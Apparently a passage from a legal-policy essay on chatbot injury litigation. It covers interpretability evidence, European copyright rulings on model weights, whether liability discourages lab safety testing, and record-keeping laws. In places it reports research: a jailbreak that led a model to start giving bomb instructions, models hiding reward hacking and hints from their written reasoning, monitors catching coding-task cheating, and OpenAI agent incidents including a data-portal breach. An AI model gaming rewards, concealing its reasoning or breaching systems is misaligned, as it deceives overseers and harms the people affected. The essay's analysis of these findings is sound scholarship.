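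Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. They also examined a prompt that tricked the model into spelling "bomb" from the initials of other words and starting to give instructions for making one. The graph suggested that features for finishing a grammatical sentence had delayed the refusal until the sentence ended, which is the kind of explanation an injury plaintiff would want.

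The same researchers reported that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their best substitute model picked the same next word as the original only about half the time. Understanding the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of skilled work, so a conversation that ran for months is far beyond what the method can handle.

### Does the written reasoning show the real cause?

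Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Jurors could read this reasoning without special training, and some would take it for a confession. The company may show users only a summary, so a plaintiff should ask for the full text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested how completely a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer. They added hints to exam questions and selected the cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In another experiment, models learned to exploit errors in a scoring system more than 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

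A model's written account of its reasoning can also describe a method it didn't use. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Anthropic's graph showed one path estimating the size of the answer and another working out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the textbook method of carrying the one.

Written reasoning is still useful evidence. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a monitor given a model's reasoning caught 95% of its attempts to cheat on coding tasks, compared with 60% for one given only its actions. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for reasoning that contradicted itself on ordinary questions, without planted hints, and found rates from 13% for GPT-4o mini down to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. A passage that identifies the user as a child, followed by help with a suicide plan, would be strong evidence that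 the information was available and that no safeguard acted on it. The absence of such a passage proves much less, because written reasoning often omits what influenced the model.

### How these methods would fare under Daubert

No court appears to have ruled on whether an interpretability finding about a language model is admissible. The table applies the *Daubert* factors and includes replayed conversations for comparison.

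| Method | Testing and error rate | Outside review and standards | Acceptance | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversation | Repeatable; the expert can calculate the sampling error | Ordinary statistics, but no standard for grading replies | Wide | Probably admissible |
| Probe | Measurable on labelled texts; less certain on unfamiliar ones | Many conference papers; no agreed threshold | Wide, as a detector | Admissible to show that a detector was feasible |
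| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Features vary between training runs; no error rate for their names | Many papers, some of them critical | Disputed | Weak unless other evidence supports it |
| Steering | Repeatable, but the effects vary between prompts | Many papers; no standard strength | Wide as an experiment, disputed as an explanation | Useful to support a probe |
| Attribution graph | Researchers can check it by intervening; fails on most prompts | Anthropic published the main papers itself; no standards | Too new to judge | Hard to admit |
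| Written reasoning | Omissions are common; the rate depends on the task | Many papers; no standards | Accepted for monitoring, not as a full explanation | Admissible as a record, not as proof of cause |

A method that fails this test may still matter if the company used it. If a lab's researchers reported before launch that they had found a pattern linked to encouraging self-harm, the plaintiff could offer their report as evidence that executives had been warned. The jury wouldn't have to accept that the researchers had interpreted the pattern correctly. It would be awkward for the lab to attack its own scientists' work, though it could fairly argue that a tentative finding didn't justify delaying the release.

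### Getty, GEMA and what weights contain

Two European courts, ruling within a week of each other in November 2025, reached conclusions about what is inside a model. Neither ruling binds an American court, and both were copyright cases that judges decided without juries or the *Daubert* test. They still show how a judge can deal with weights that nobody can read.

Getty Images claimed in the High Court in London that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Both sides agreed on a technical primer and their experts wrote a joint statement, which spared the judge much of the usual dispute between experts. The experts agreed that the model's weights did not directly store the training images. One noted that the weights took up 3.44 gigabytes, while a dataset used in training took up about 220 terabytes, some 64,000 times as much.

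That comparison shows that the weights can't contain every training image, though they could contain some. The experts also agreed that such a model can memorise individual images and reproduce them almost exactly, most likely because those images appear many times in the training data. But Getty didn't allege that this had happened to any of its photographs, and offered no evidence of it. It argued that copying the images during training was enough to make the weights an infringing copy. The judge disagreed, holding that an infringing copy must at some point have contained a copy of the work, and that these weights never had.

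The Munich Regional Court (2025) ruled largely in favour of GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, in its suit against OpenAI over song lyrics and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI argued that no identifiable piece of data in the models embodied the lyrics, and that the probability of any sequence of words emerged only when a user entered a prompt. It also argued that nobody could infer from an answer what the weights contained, and that nearly all the answers GEMA relied on were inaccurate inventions rather than word-for-word copies.

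In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court inferred from the models' outputs that they had memorised song lyrics. Nobody disputed that the lyrics had been in the training data, and the models produced them in reply to prompts as simple as a request for the words of a named song. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* explains that the court considered the texts too long and complex for coincidence, relied on published research about memorisation, and did not require GEMA to point to specific data inside the model. The judges wrote that "it can remain open how memorization works in detail", as translated in Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

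The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The courts applied different statutes, and GEMA proved that particular works came out of the model, which Getty didn't try to do. The disagreement became sharper in July 2026, when the Munich court ruled for GEMA against the music generator Suno and again found that the model had memorised the works, according to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard detail but keep a recognisable version of a picture or song. The London judge had found both sides' analogies so contentious that she refused to rely on any of them. The Munich judges also made their own musicological comparison of the songs, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses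 GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*. An American judge would normally leave that comparison to experts and the jury.

These rulings are not final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The High Court's ruling of 16 December 2025 in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* let Getty appeal on what the judge called a "pure question of law". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case, and no decision seems to have followed yet. Because Getty's appeal concerns the meaning of a statute, it is unlikely to change the findings about how the model works.

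An injured plaintiff can use GEMA's method. If the preserved model repeatedly gives the same dangerous advice in reply to plain questions, a jury can infer that the product is at fault without an expert who can locate the fault in the weights. Simple prompts strengthen this inference because the company can't blame the user for tricking the model. But long lyrics are an unusually easy case, since a long passage that matches the original almost has to come from the training data. Dangerous advice could have many sources, so the same evidence would prove that the chatbot had a fault but not which of the company's decisions caused it.

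## Does the risk of disclosure change what labs test and write down?

An expert can interpret a test only if the lab ran it and somebody kept the result. A company that could lose a lawsuit because of such records has a reason to test less, write less down or send the work through its lawyers. Documents from Meta, Google and General Motors show managers and lawyers trying to control what staff studied or wrote down. The evidence about AI labs is more limited, and some of it suggests the opposite.

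### When is a test worth running?

In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992), the economist Steven Shavell asked whether the threat of a lawsuit gives people the right incentive to learn about the dangers they create. In theory, strict liability does, because a company that must pay for all the harm its product causes, whatever it knew, saves the full cost of any harm that a test helps it prevent. Negligence can work as well if courts ask what the company should have found out. But if they ask only what it actually knew, the company could defend itself by showing that it did not know about the danger.

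Punitive damages complicate this because they depend partly on what the company knew. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a test costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would cost the company $60 million in liability. If the company doesn't test, it expects to lose $6 million (10% of $60 million). If it tests and can remove the flaw completely for $5 million, it expects to spend $1.5 million ($1 million on the test plus 10% of the $5 million repair), so testing saves it an expected $4.5 million.

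Faults in language models are rarely that easy to remove. Suppose the repair only halves the liability, to $30 million, and juries then double the rest because the test record proves the company knew about the flaw. A company that finds the flaw now loses $65 million, including the repair. This means a company that tests expects to lose $7.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than if it hadn't tested.

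Courts could reverse this by penalising companies that failed to test. If the penalty raised the cost of a flaw from $60 million to $90 million, a company that didn't test would expect to lose $9 million, and testing would again save it $1.5 million.

| Assumptions | Expected cost without the test | Expected cost with the test | Result of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair removes the flaw | $6 million | $1.5 million | Gains $4.5 million |
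| The repair halves the liability, and the record doubles the rest | $6 million | $7.5 million | Loses $1.5 million |
| The same, but courts penalise failure to test | $9 million | $7.5 million | Gains $1.5 million |

Users are worse off if the company skips a test because it would lose money by testing. If $60 million is a fair measure of the harm, the test and the partial repair would cost $1.5 million and prevent $3 million of harm on average.

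Whether testing makes financial sense also depends on how likely plaintiffs are to get the record. If juries double the remaining liability only when they see the record, a company facing the $60 million liability breaks even on testing at a 50% chance that they will see it, and has a reason to test if the chance is lower. Attorney-client privilege can therefore encourage a company to test, while making the results harder for injured people to use.

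Small companies have less reason to test because they can't lose more than they own. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) discusses this as the problem of "judgment-proof" defendants. In the example, a start-up with $15 million would only break even on the test, even if the repair removed the flaw completely.

Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997) that tort law often rewards manufacturers for not testing. People who fall ill have to prove that a chemical caused the illness, and the manufacturer is usually best placed to do the research. If it does none, the plaintiffs may have no evidence to cite. Wagner (2004) found that regulation makes the problem worse, because existing laws often don't require companies to assess the harm they may cause, and penalise them with more regulation when they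 do.

Ignorance of a product's harms protects a chatbot company less than it protects a chemical manufacturer. Cancer may appear decades after exposure to a chemical, but a dangerous reply is visible in the chat, and outside researchers can test a chatbot cheaply. A lab gains more from ignorance about things that only it can study, such as how often its users' conversations deteriorate over several months.

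In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the suit over Idaho's formula for disability care budgets, the plaintiffs asked for records of accuracy and bias tests and learned that the state had never run any. The judge still ruled for them in 2016, holding that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. The state may never have thought of testing the formula, so the case is not evidence of deliberate ignorance. A family suing a chatbot company that had no test records would have to pay for its own tests to prove that the product was defective.

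### Meta's research on teenagers

On 14 September 2021, *The Wall Street Journal* reported on leaked research by Facebook, now Meta. In one study, 32% of teenage girls said that when they already felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The next day Mark Zuckerberg emailed top executives to ask whether the company should change how it studied social issues. New Mexico's attorney general obtained the emails in discovery, and The Verge described them in *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* (2026).

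Zuckerberg wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", and that its approach had "worked surprisingly well for them". He thought YouTube deliberately avoided looking. Two executives wanted the research to continue, though one of them, Javier Olivan, suggested limiting it to areas where a problem clearly correlated with the use of Meta's products. That limit would make it hard to discover new problems. Another executive, Guy Rosen, set out options that ranged from centralising the teams that studied sensitive topics to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when necessary. The executives chose to centralise the teams.

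The words "privileged and confidential" in the subject line of Zuckerberg's email did not keep it out of court. The emails are good evidence that disclosure changed how Meta organised its research. But the executives were reacting to a leak and its press coverage, and the published passages don't mention lawsuits.

Evidence about lawsuits comes from four documents written between November 2022 and July 2023, when Meta already faced combined federal lawsuits over teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams describes them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (2025). In two, researchers passed on advice from Meta's lawyers to remove findings that showed the company knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable, because government investigators could use those findings. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block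 or redesign research on harm to teenagers. The fourth recounted legal advice about researchers' planned presentation to executives on harmful content.

Judge Williams held that privilege did not cover the documents because there was probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed the advice to obscure its liability. She said in a footnote that she was not deciding whether it had done so. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

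Two California courts considered the same documents in January 2026 and declined to apply the crime-fraud exception. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026), which supports Meta, describes both rulings. The federal court found no sign that anyone had destroyed evidence, because the versions from before and after the advice both existed. The Los Angeles court held that a company's lawyers may give confidential advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, provided nobody destroys the evidence or conceals it in litigation. In July, the District of Columbia's highest court left Judge Williams' ruling in place because it was not a "clear and indisputable error", which is much weaker than agreeing with it (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

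Under the Los Angeles ruling, jurors can hear that Meta redirected a study or kept it private, but not the legal advice behind that decision. In August, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers was less favourable to Meta during a federal trial in Oakland. She considered a lawyer's comments on ongoing research to be business advice, which privilege doesn't cover, according to the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). She also said that if a lawyer privately told a researcher to change a report, the researcher could still testify about the original version. A family suing an AI company should therefore ask for every draft of a safety study, even if it can't get the lawyers' comments.

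Meta's research hurt it at trial. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in a suit by a young woman who started using Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed the jury internal documents from Zuckerberg and other executives, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). A New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta, and in August a judge there ordered it to pay another $567 million to remedy harm to young people, according to Gil's *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'* (2026).

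TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* reports that jurors also saw a study Meta had halted, which suggested that people who used Facebook less became less depressed and anxious. Meta has said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. The study dated from 2020, so the 2021 leak can't explain why Meta stopped it.

The Oakland trial ended on 26 August, eight days after it began, when Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). About $5 billion of that depends on Meta's competitors accepting similar obligations (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, noted that the states had relied heavily on Meta's own research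 and messages. If a judge approves the settlement, an independent auditor would get access to Meta's internal documents, and Meta's staff would have to assume that someone outside the company might read what they write.

Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both spring trials, told CNBC that Meta's research findings seemed to contradict the way the company portrayed itself in public. An executive could still conclude from the trial results that Meta should have done less research. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) suggests that AI companies must now decide whether to keep funding such research or suppress it, but they could also publish more of it. If Meta had announced its findings in 2021, the states would have had a weaker claim that it misled the public, although an injured user could still have argued that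 Instagram was dangerous.

A senior data analyst at Meta told a Tennessee jury in August that the company shouldn't release its user research because people would "misinterpret" and "misrepresent" it, as they had after the leak, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

### Google's chats and General Motors' word list

Google trained its staff to "Communicate with Care" in live group sessions on how to handle written communications, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2023). One senior employee could not remember a time in the previous five or six years when he had not been under an order to preserve evidence for at least one lawsuit.

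From 2008, Google automatically deleted many staff chats, typically after 24 hours. *Revisiting Litigation Alleging Google Discovery Violations* by Ben Edelman, a longtime critic of the company, reports that Google told staff in training that chat was "better than email" because it was not retained in the same way. Edelman adds that chief executive Sundar Pichai asked to turn off a chat's history, and testified that he knew such chats would disappear even if staff had a duty to keep them.

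The Justice Department also accused Google of telling staff to add lawyers and privilege labels to sensitive emails when they did not need legal advice. In many of these emails the lawyer never replied. Proskauer reports that the judge didn't think he had the power to punish this practice because it took place before the lawsuit, but he ordered Google to recheck its privilege claims. According to Legal Dive, Google replied that it took its duty to preserve documents seriously and educated its staff about legal privilege.

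Two courts responded differently to these habits. In the Play Store litigation, Judge James Donato found that Google had deliberately let evidence disappear, and he later told the jury in Epic Games' case that it could assume the lost chats were unfavourable to Google. Epic won in December 2023. In the Justice Department's case over internet search, Judge Amit Mehta said in August 2024 that he was surprised by "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail". But he imposed no sanctions because he could find Google liable without them, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback'*.

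Google's case is strong evidence that a company can change how thousands of people write, but weaker evidence about safety testing. Antitrust lawyers look for messages about crushing competitors, and staff can stop writing those without making the product worse. But an AI lab whose engineers stopped writing about failed tests would have trouble fixing the failures.

General Motors tried to control the words its engineers used when writing about safety. A 2008 training presentation listed 69 words and phrases to avoid, including "deathtrap", "widow-maker", "rolling sarcophagus", "safety" and "defect". It recommended replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design". The regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, made the list public in a May 2014 consent order, under which GM paid $35 million for failing to report faulty ignition switches in time. The switches could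 slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags.

Anton Valukas, a lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in June 2014 that some employees had taken no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want notes. But he traced much of the delay to engineers who had treated the stalling cars as an inconvenience for customers instead of a safety problem. They had begun doing so years before the presentation, so the list can't have caused the original mistake, though it may have made the mistake harder to correct.

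Lawyers commonly give milder advice of this kind. *Ten Steps to Avoid Creating the Internal Document from Hell* (2023), an article from an association of company lawyers cited by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, tells staff to make clear when they are offering an opinion and not to write legal conclusions such as "this is negligence". Some of this advice improves the records, because an expert can do more with "the model failed 14 of 200 conversations about suicide" than with "this thing is a deathtrap". But an engineer who feels unable to write "unsafe" may not warn anyone at all.

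### What have AI labs changed?

No public document appears to show an AI lab cancelling a safety test because a plaintiff might obtain the result, but this is weak reassurance. GM's word list and Google's chat practices became public only through investigations and lawsuits, years after the practices began, and families have only started to seek safety records from AI labs. A test that nobody ran also leaves less evidence than a deleted message.

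Eichen and colleagues advised companies to put some red-teaming under privilege, and Workday shielded its bias tests that way. The public does not know how many AI labs do the same with safety tests. The closest evidence of a lab avoiding written records is the testimony about disappearing messages at xAI, which concerned business discussions in general, not safety tests.

Labs do withhold parts of the reports they publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the evaluator METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. That reason is unrelated to lawsuits, and it is plausible because the report concerned how quickly AI was speeding up the company's own research. A redaction also leaves the original intact, and it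 may even help a plaintiff by proving that a fuller version exists and showing roughly where to look.

OpenAI has published more about its failures while under legal pressure. By 16 October 2026, it had disclosed 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). By then, the FTC was investigating the company and eight more states had just sued it. However, OpenAI chose what to include and did not always disclose problems quickly. One of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The reason for the delay is not public.

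Other documented changes seem to have more to do with competition than with lawsuits. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that staff and outside testers had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months for some earlier ones. Its sources blamed pressure to release models quickly. The same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Nothing in these accounts supports the idea that OpenAI wanted fewer published results because it faced lawsuits, though a plaintiff could argue that it did.

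Former staff have complained about limits on what they could publish or say. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, wrote when he left in October 2024 that some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry but that for him they had "become too much". He attributed the limits to OpenAI's high profile. In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that an economist, Tom Cunningham, had quit OpenAI after concluding that its economic research was turning into advocacy. People familiar with the matter said the company had grown more reluctant to publish findings about AI's harm to the economy. This account is closer than Brundage's to what happened at Meta, but it concerns harm to jobs rather than injuries, and reluctance to publish research rather than to do it.

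OpenAI also used to discourage criticism through its exit agreements. In May 2024 *Vox* revealed that departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to disparage the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former staff from the promise. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI labs, several of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that labs hold substantial private information about the risks of their systems and the adequacy of their safeguards, and have only weak obligations to share it. That suggests the records exist but outsiders can't see them, which is a different problem from labs not creating records.

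David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls. Robinson would be a valuable witness about what his team left out of the reports and who decided to omit it, but his criticism alone does not prove that lawyers influenced those decisions.

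To find direct evidence that the risk of disclosure changed what a lab tested or wrote down, a plaintiff could request test plans that staff proposed and managers rejected, records of changes to how long the company keeps chats, and any training on how to write about safety. The company could claim privilege for some of that training, but the GM and Google materials reached the public. In depositions, lawyers could ask researchers which studies they wanted to run but didn't, and why.

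### Why a lab might test and write anyway

Engineers need written records to fix complicated products. GM's ignition switch is again an example. In 2006 a GM engineer approved a stronger switch without giving it a new part number. For years, GM's own investigators could not understand why newer cars had fewer failures. An expert working for a dead driver's family then took apart old and new switches and found that they differed. GM later paid $900 million to settle a criminal case, and a compensation fund linked the switches to 124 deaths.

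An AI lab would find it even harder to work from memory. It may test hundreds of versions of a model, each on thousands of prompts, and its engineers have to compare the results. The testing software normally saves the transcripts automatically, so someone would have to decide to turn that off, and would probably leave a record of doing so.

A lab that doesn't test can also look careless. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of experts in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. The Raines make a similar argument when they accuse OpenAI of compressing its safety tests into a week. As more labs publish test results on suicide and self-harm, a company that has none will find it harder to argue that a reasonable developer would have skipped such tests. In the earlier example, this raises the cost of an untested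 flaw, and testing becomes the cheaper choice once that cost exceeds $75 million.

Companies can also use good test results in their defence. OpenAI has pointed to its testing of GPT-4o in response to the Raines' lawsuit. Evidence that a lab looked for a danger and tried to reduce it can also persuade a jury not to award punitive damages. Apple's approach, which Zuckerberg seemed to envy, has not kept it out of court. In December 2024 victims of child sexual abuse sued Apple for abandoning a tool that would have searched for images of abuse.

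Labs also have commercial reasons to publish. Detailed reports help them attract researchers and reassure business customers, who could themselves be sued over an AI product. Labs that sell shares to the public must also tell investors about serious risks. In *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*, Olson (2026) expected liability to feature prominently in what Anthropic and OpenAI told shareholders. Investors as well as users could sue a company that hid a known danger.

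OpenAI's conduct after the Raines sued fits this view better than the theory of chosen ignorance. Within about two months, the company had created new tests of mental-health conversations, estimated how many users showed signs of suicidal planning, and published the August model's 27.3% score. The lawsuit may have prompted this work, or OpenAI may have already planned it. The results were also good publicity because they showed a large improvement, and OpenAI might have been less willing to publish the 27.3% if the new model had scored no better.

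## Could the law get the evidence without discouraging the testing?

A lab's reasons to test depend partly on what a court may later do with the results, and lawmakers can change that. They can keep safety work out of evidence, order companies to make and keep records, penalise companies that withhold them, or limit the liability of those that publish them. Legislatures have tried all four, though more often for hospitals, aircraft and medicines than for chatbots.

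### Keeping safety work out of evidence

Rule 407 stops plaintiffs in federal court from using a later fix to prove negligence or a defect, mainly to avoid discouraging repairs. The textbook *Understanding Evidence* gives a second reason for the rule: a repair is weak proof of fault, because careful owners also make repairs after an accident. The rule also covers new warnings, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence*, so a company could add a crisis-line notice to its app after a user's death without giving the family proof that the app had needed one.

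The rule on remedial measures gives testing much less protection, because it covers the fix but not the work that led to it. In *Prentiss & Carlisle v. Koehring-Waterous* (1992), a suit over a fire in a logging machine, a federal appeals court in Boston held that a company's analysis of an accident isn't a remedial measure, even if it leads to one. Courts would probably treat an AI lab's incident report the same way.

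The rule also doesn't cover measures that a company took before the injury, as North Dakota Courts' *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* (2014) explains. This gives odd results when a company keeps changing a product while millions of people use it. If a lab strengthens its self-harm filter in May, the family of someone who died in April can't use the update to prove a defect in federal court, but the family of someone who died in June can.

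The main objection to the rule comes from *Ault*, in which California's supreme court exempted strict liability claims from the state's version. The court thought a mass producer would improve a dangerous product anyway, because leaving it alone would bring more injuries and more lawsuits. That seems right for a chatbot. The best reply is that the rule does plaintiffs little harm, since they can still obtain the record of the fix and use it for other purposes. It is hard to test whether the rule changes anyone's behaviour, because a company that sells in every state has to assume that a California jury may hear about the fix.

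Hospitals have broader protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send reports of errors and near misses to an outside organisation that studies them. Courts generally can't order the hospital to produce those reports, or the analysis, in a civil suit. The patient's medical record stays available, as does information the hospital collected separately for other purposes.

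The health department's inspector general reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and that 80% of those hospitals believed the feedback had helped prevent harm. But the same office found that 27% of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, suffered harm in October 2008, and 25% in October 2018. The Act seems to have persuaded hospitals to share reports, but there is little sign that patients became much safer.

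Critics object that the privilege hides the most useful evidence from the people who were hurt. Defenders answer that patients keep the original records, which show what happened to them. That answer works less well for a chatbot, because the chats, which correspond to the medical record, don't show how often the model failed in testing. An AI version of the Act would have to specify whether raw test transcripts count as original records. If transcripts didn't count, a lab could send every evaluation through a safety organisation and get the protection that Workday got for its bias tests, without needing its lawyers to design the evaluations.

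In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), Florida's supreme court held that the Act doesn't protect reports that state law already requires hospitals to make. Congress could write the same limit into a privilege for AI testing, so that a lab could keep its voluntary investigations private but not tests required by law.

Air-accident law divides the material differently, separating facts from conclusions. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and publishes its findings, but federal law bars its accident reports from suits for damages. Under the board's regulations, the ban covers its conclusions about the cause but not its investigators' factual reports. A family can read the conclusions and hire its own experts to prove the cause. Flying has become far safer over the decades, but better engineering and training could explain that without the evidence rule.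 The approach also depends on having an independent investigator. No American agency investigates chatbot deaths in this way, so a family that lost access to a lab's own inquiry would have nothing to replace it.

### Requiring the records

A legislature can instead order labs to keep records and leave the ordinary rules of discovery alone. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) does this for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must:

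- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
- publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

All developers of such models must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

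Almost none of this would help a family suing over a suicide. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The records would be more useful in suits over autonomous agents.

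California exempts its copies of incident reports, assessments of internal use and employees' safety reports from public-records requests. But that exemption isn't a privilege against discovery, and the statute preserves existing rights and remedies. A plaintiff should therefore be able to demand the lab's own copies in discovery if they are relevant, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

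One provision requires large developers to let safety staff report catastrophic dangers anonymously inside the company, and normally to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter. This quarterly sharing could supply the link to senior management that California requires for punitive damages.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it closer to California's statute, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers must publish their safety protocols. They must also disclose an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The maximum fines are $1 million for a first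 violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have been more useful to plaintiffs. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for five years after they stopped offering the model. California's statute, on which New York based its amendments, has no such requirement. New York also dropped third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

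The European Union's AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, document their adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out the details. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model and keep the documentation for at least ten years. If they learn that a model was involved in someone's death, they have ten days to report it.

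A lab could therefore have to report a single suicide to EU regulators but not to California's. It is less clear whether a lab has to test for self-harm before release. The code makes every signatory assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Self-harm isn't one of them, although a lab may have to add other serious risks it identifies. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets in what it receives, but that duty doesn't stop a court from ordering the lab to produce its own copy. A family suing in California could also request that copy.

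These laws are too new for anyone to know whether they work, but experience in medicine gives reason for caution. American law requires sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results within a year of completion. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had met this deadline for only 41% of the trials examined and had posted results, on time or late, for 64%. The regulator could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone.

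Another objection is that lawyers will write the mandatory reports and disclose very little in them. Penalties for misleading statements help only if somebody can compare the report with the tests behind it. A stronger rule would require labs to keep the test transcripts and, as Chou and colleagues recommend for other kinds of model, to register their plans before testing.

### Making silence costly

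European law uses the burden of proof to put pressure on companies that withhold evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new product liability directive, treats software as a product and covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in May 2026). The older rules still apply to earlier products, so GPT-4o falls outside the new directive. Courts may have to decide whether a new model inside an existing chatbot counts as a new product.

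Under Article 9, a claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, which a family with the chats could often do. The company must then disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, but only as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can take steps to protect trade secrets. It can also order the company to present the material in an easily understandable form, if the cost is reasonable. For a red-team file of thousands of conversations, a clear presentation could be as valuable as the file itself. A company that shows it needs the family's evidence can also get it.

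Under Article 10 the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but several presumptions make this easier. A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the company fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires;
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

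If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. For complicated products, the court must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

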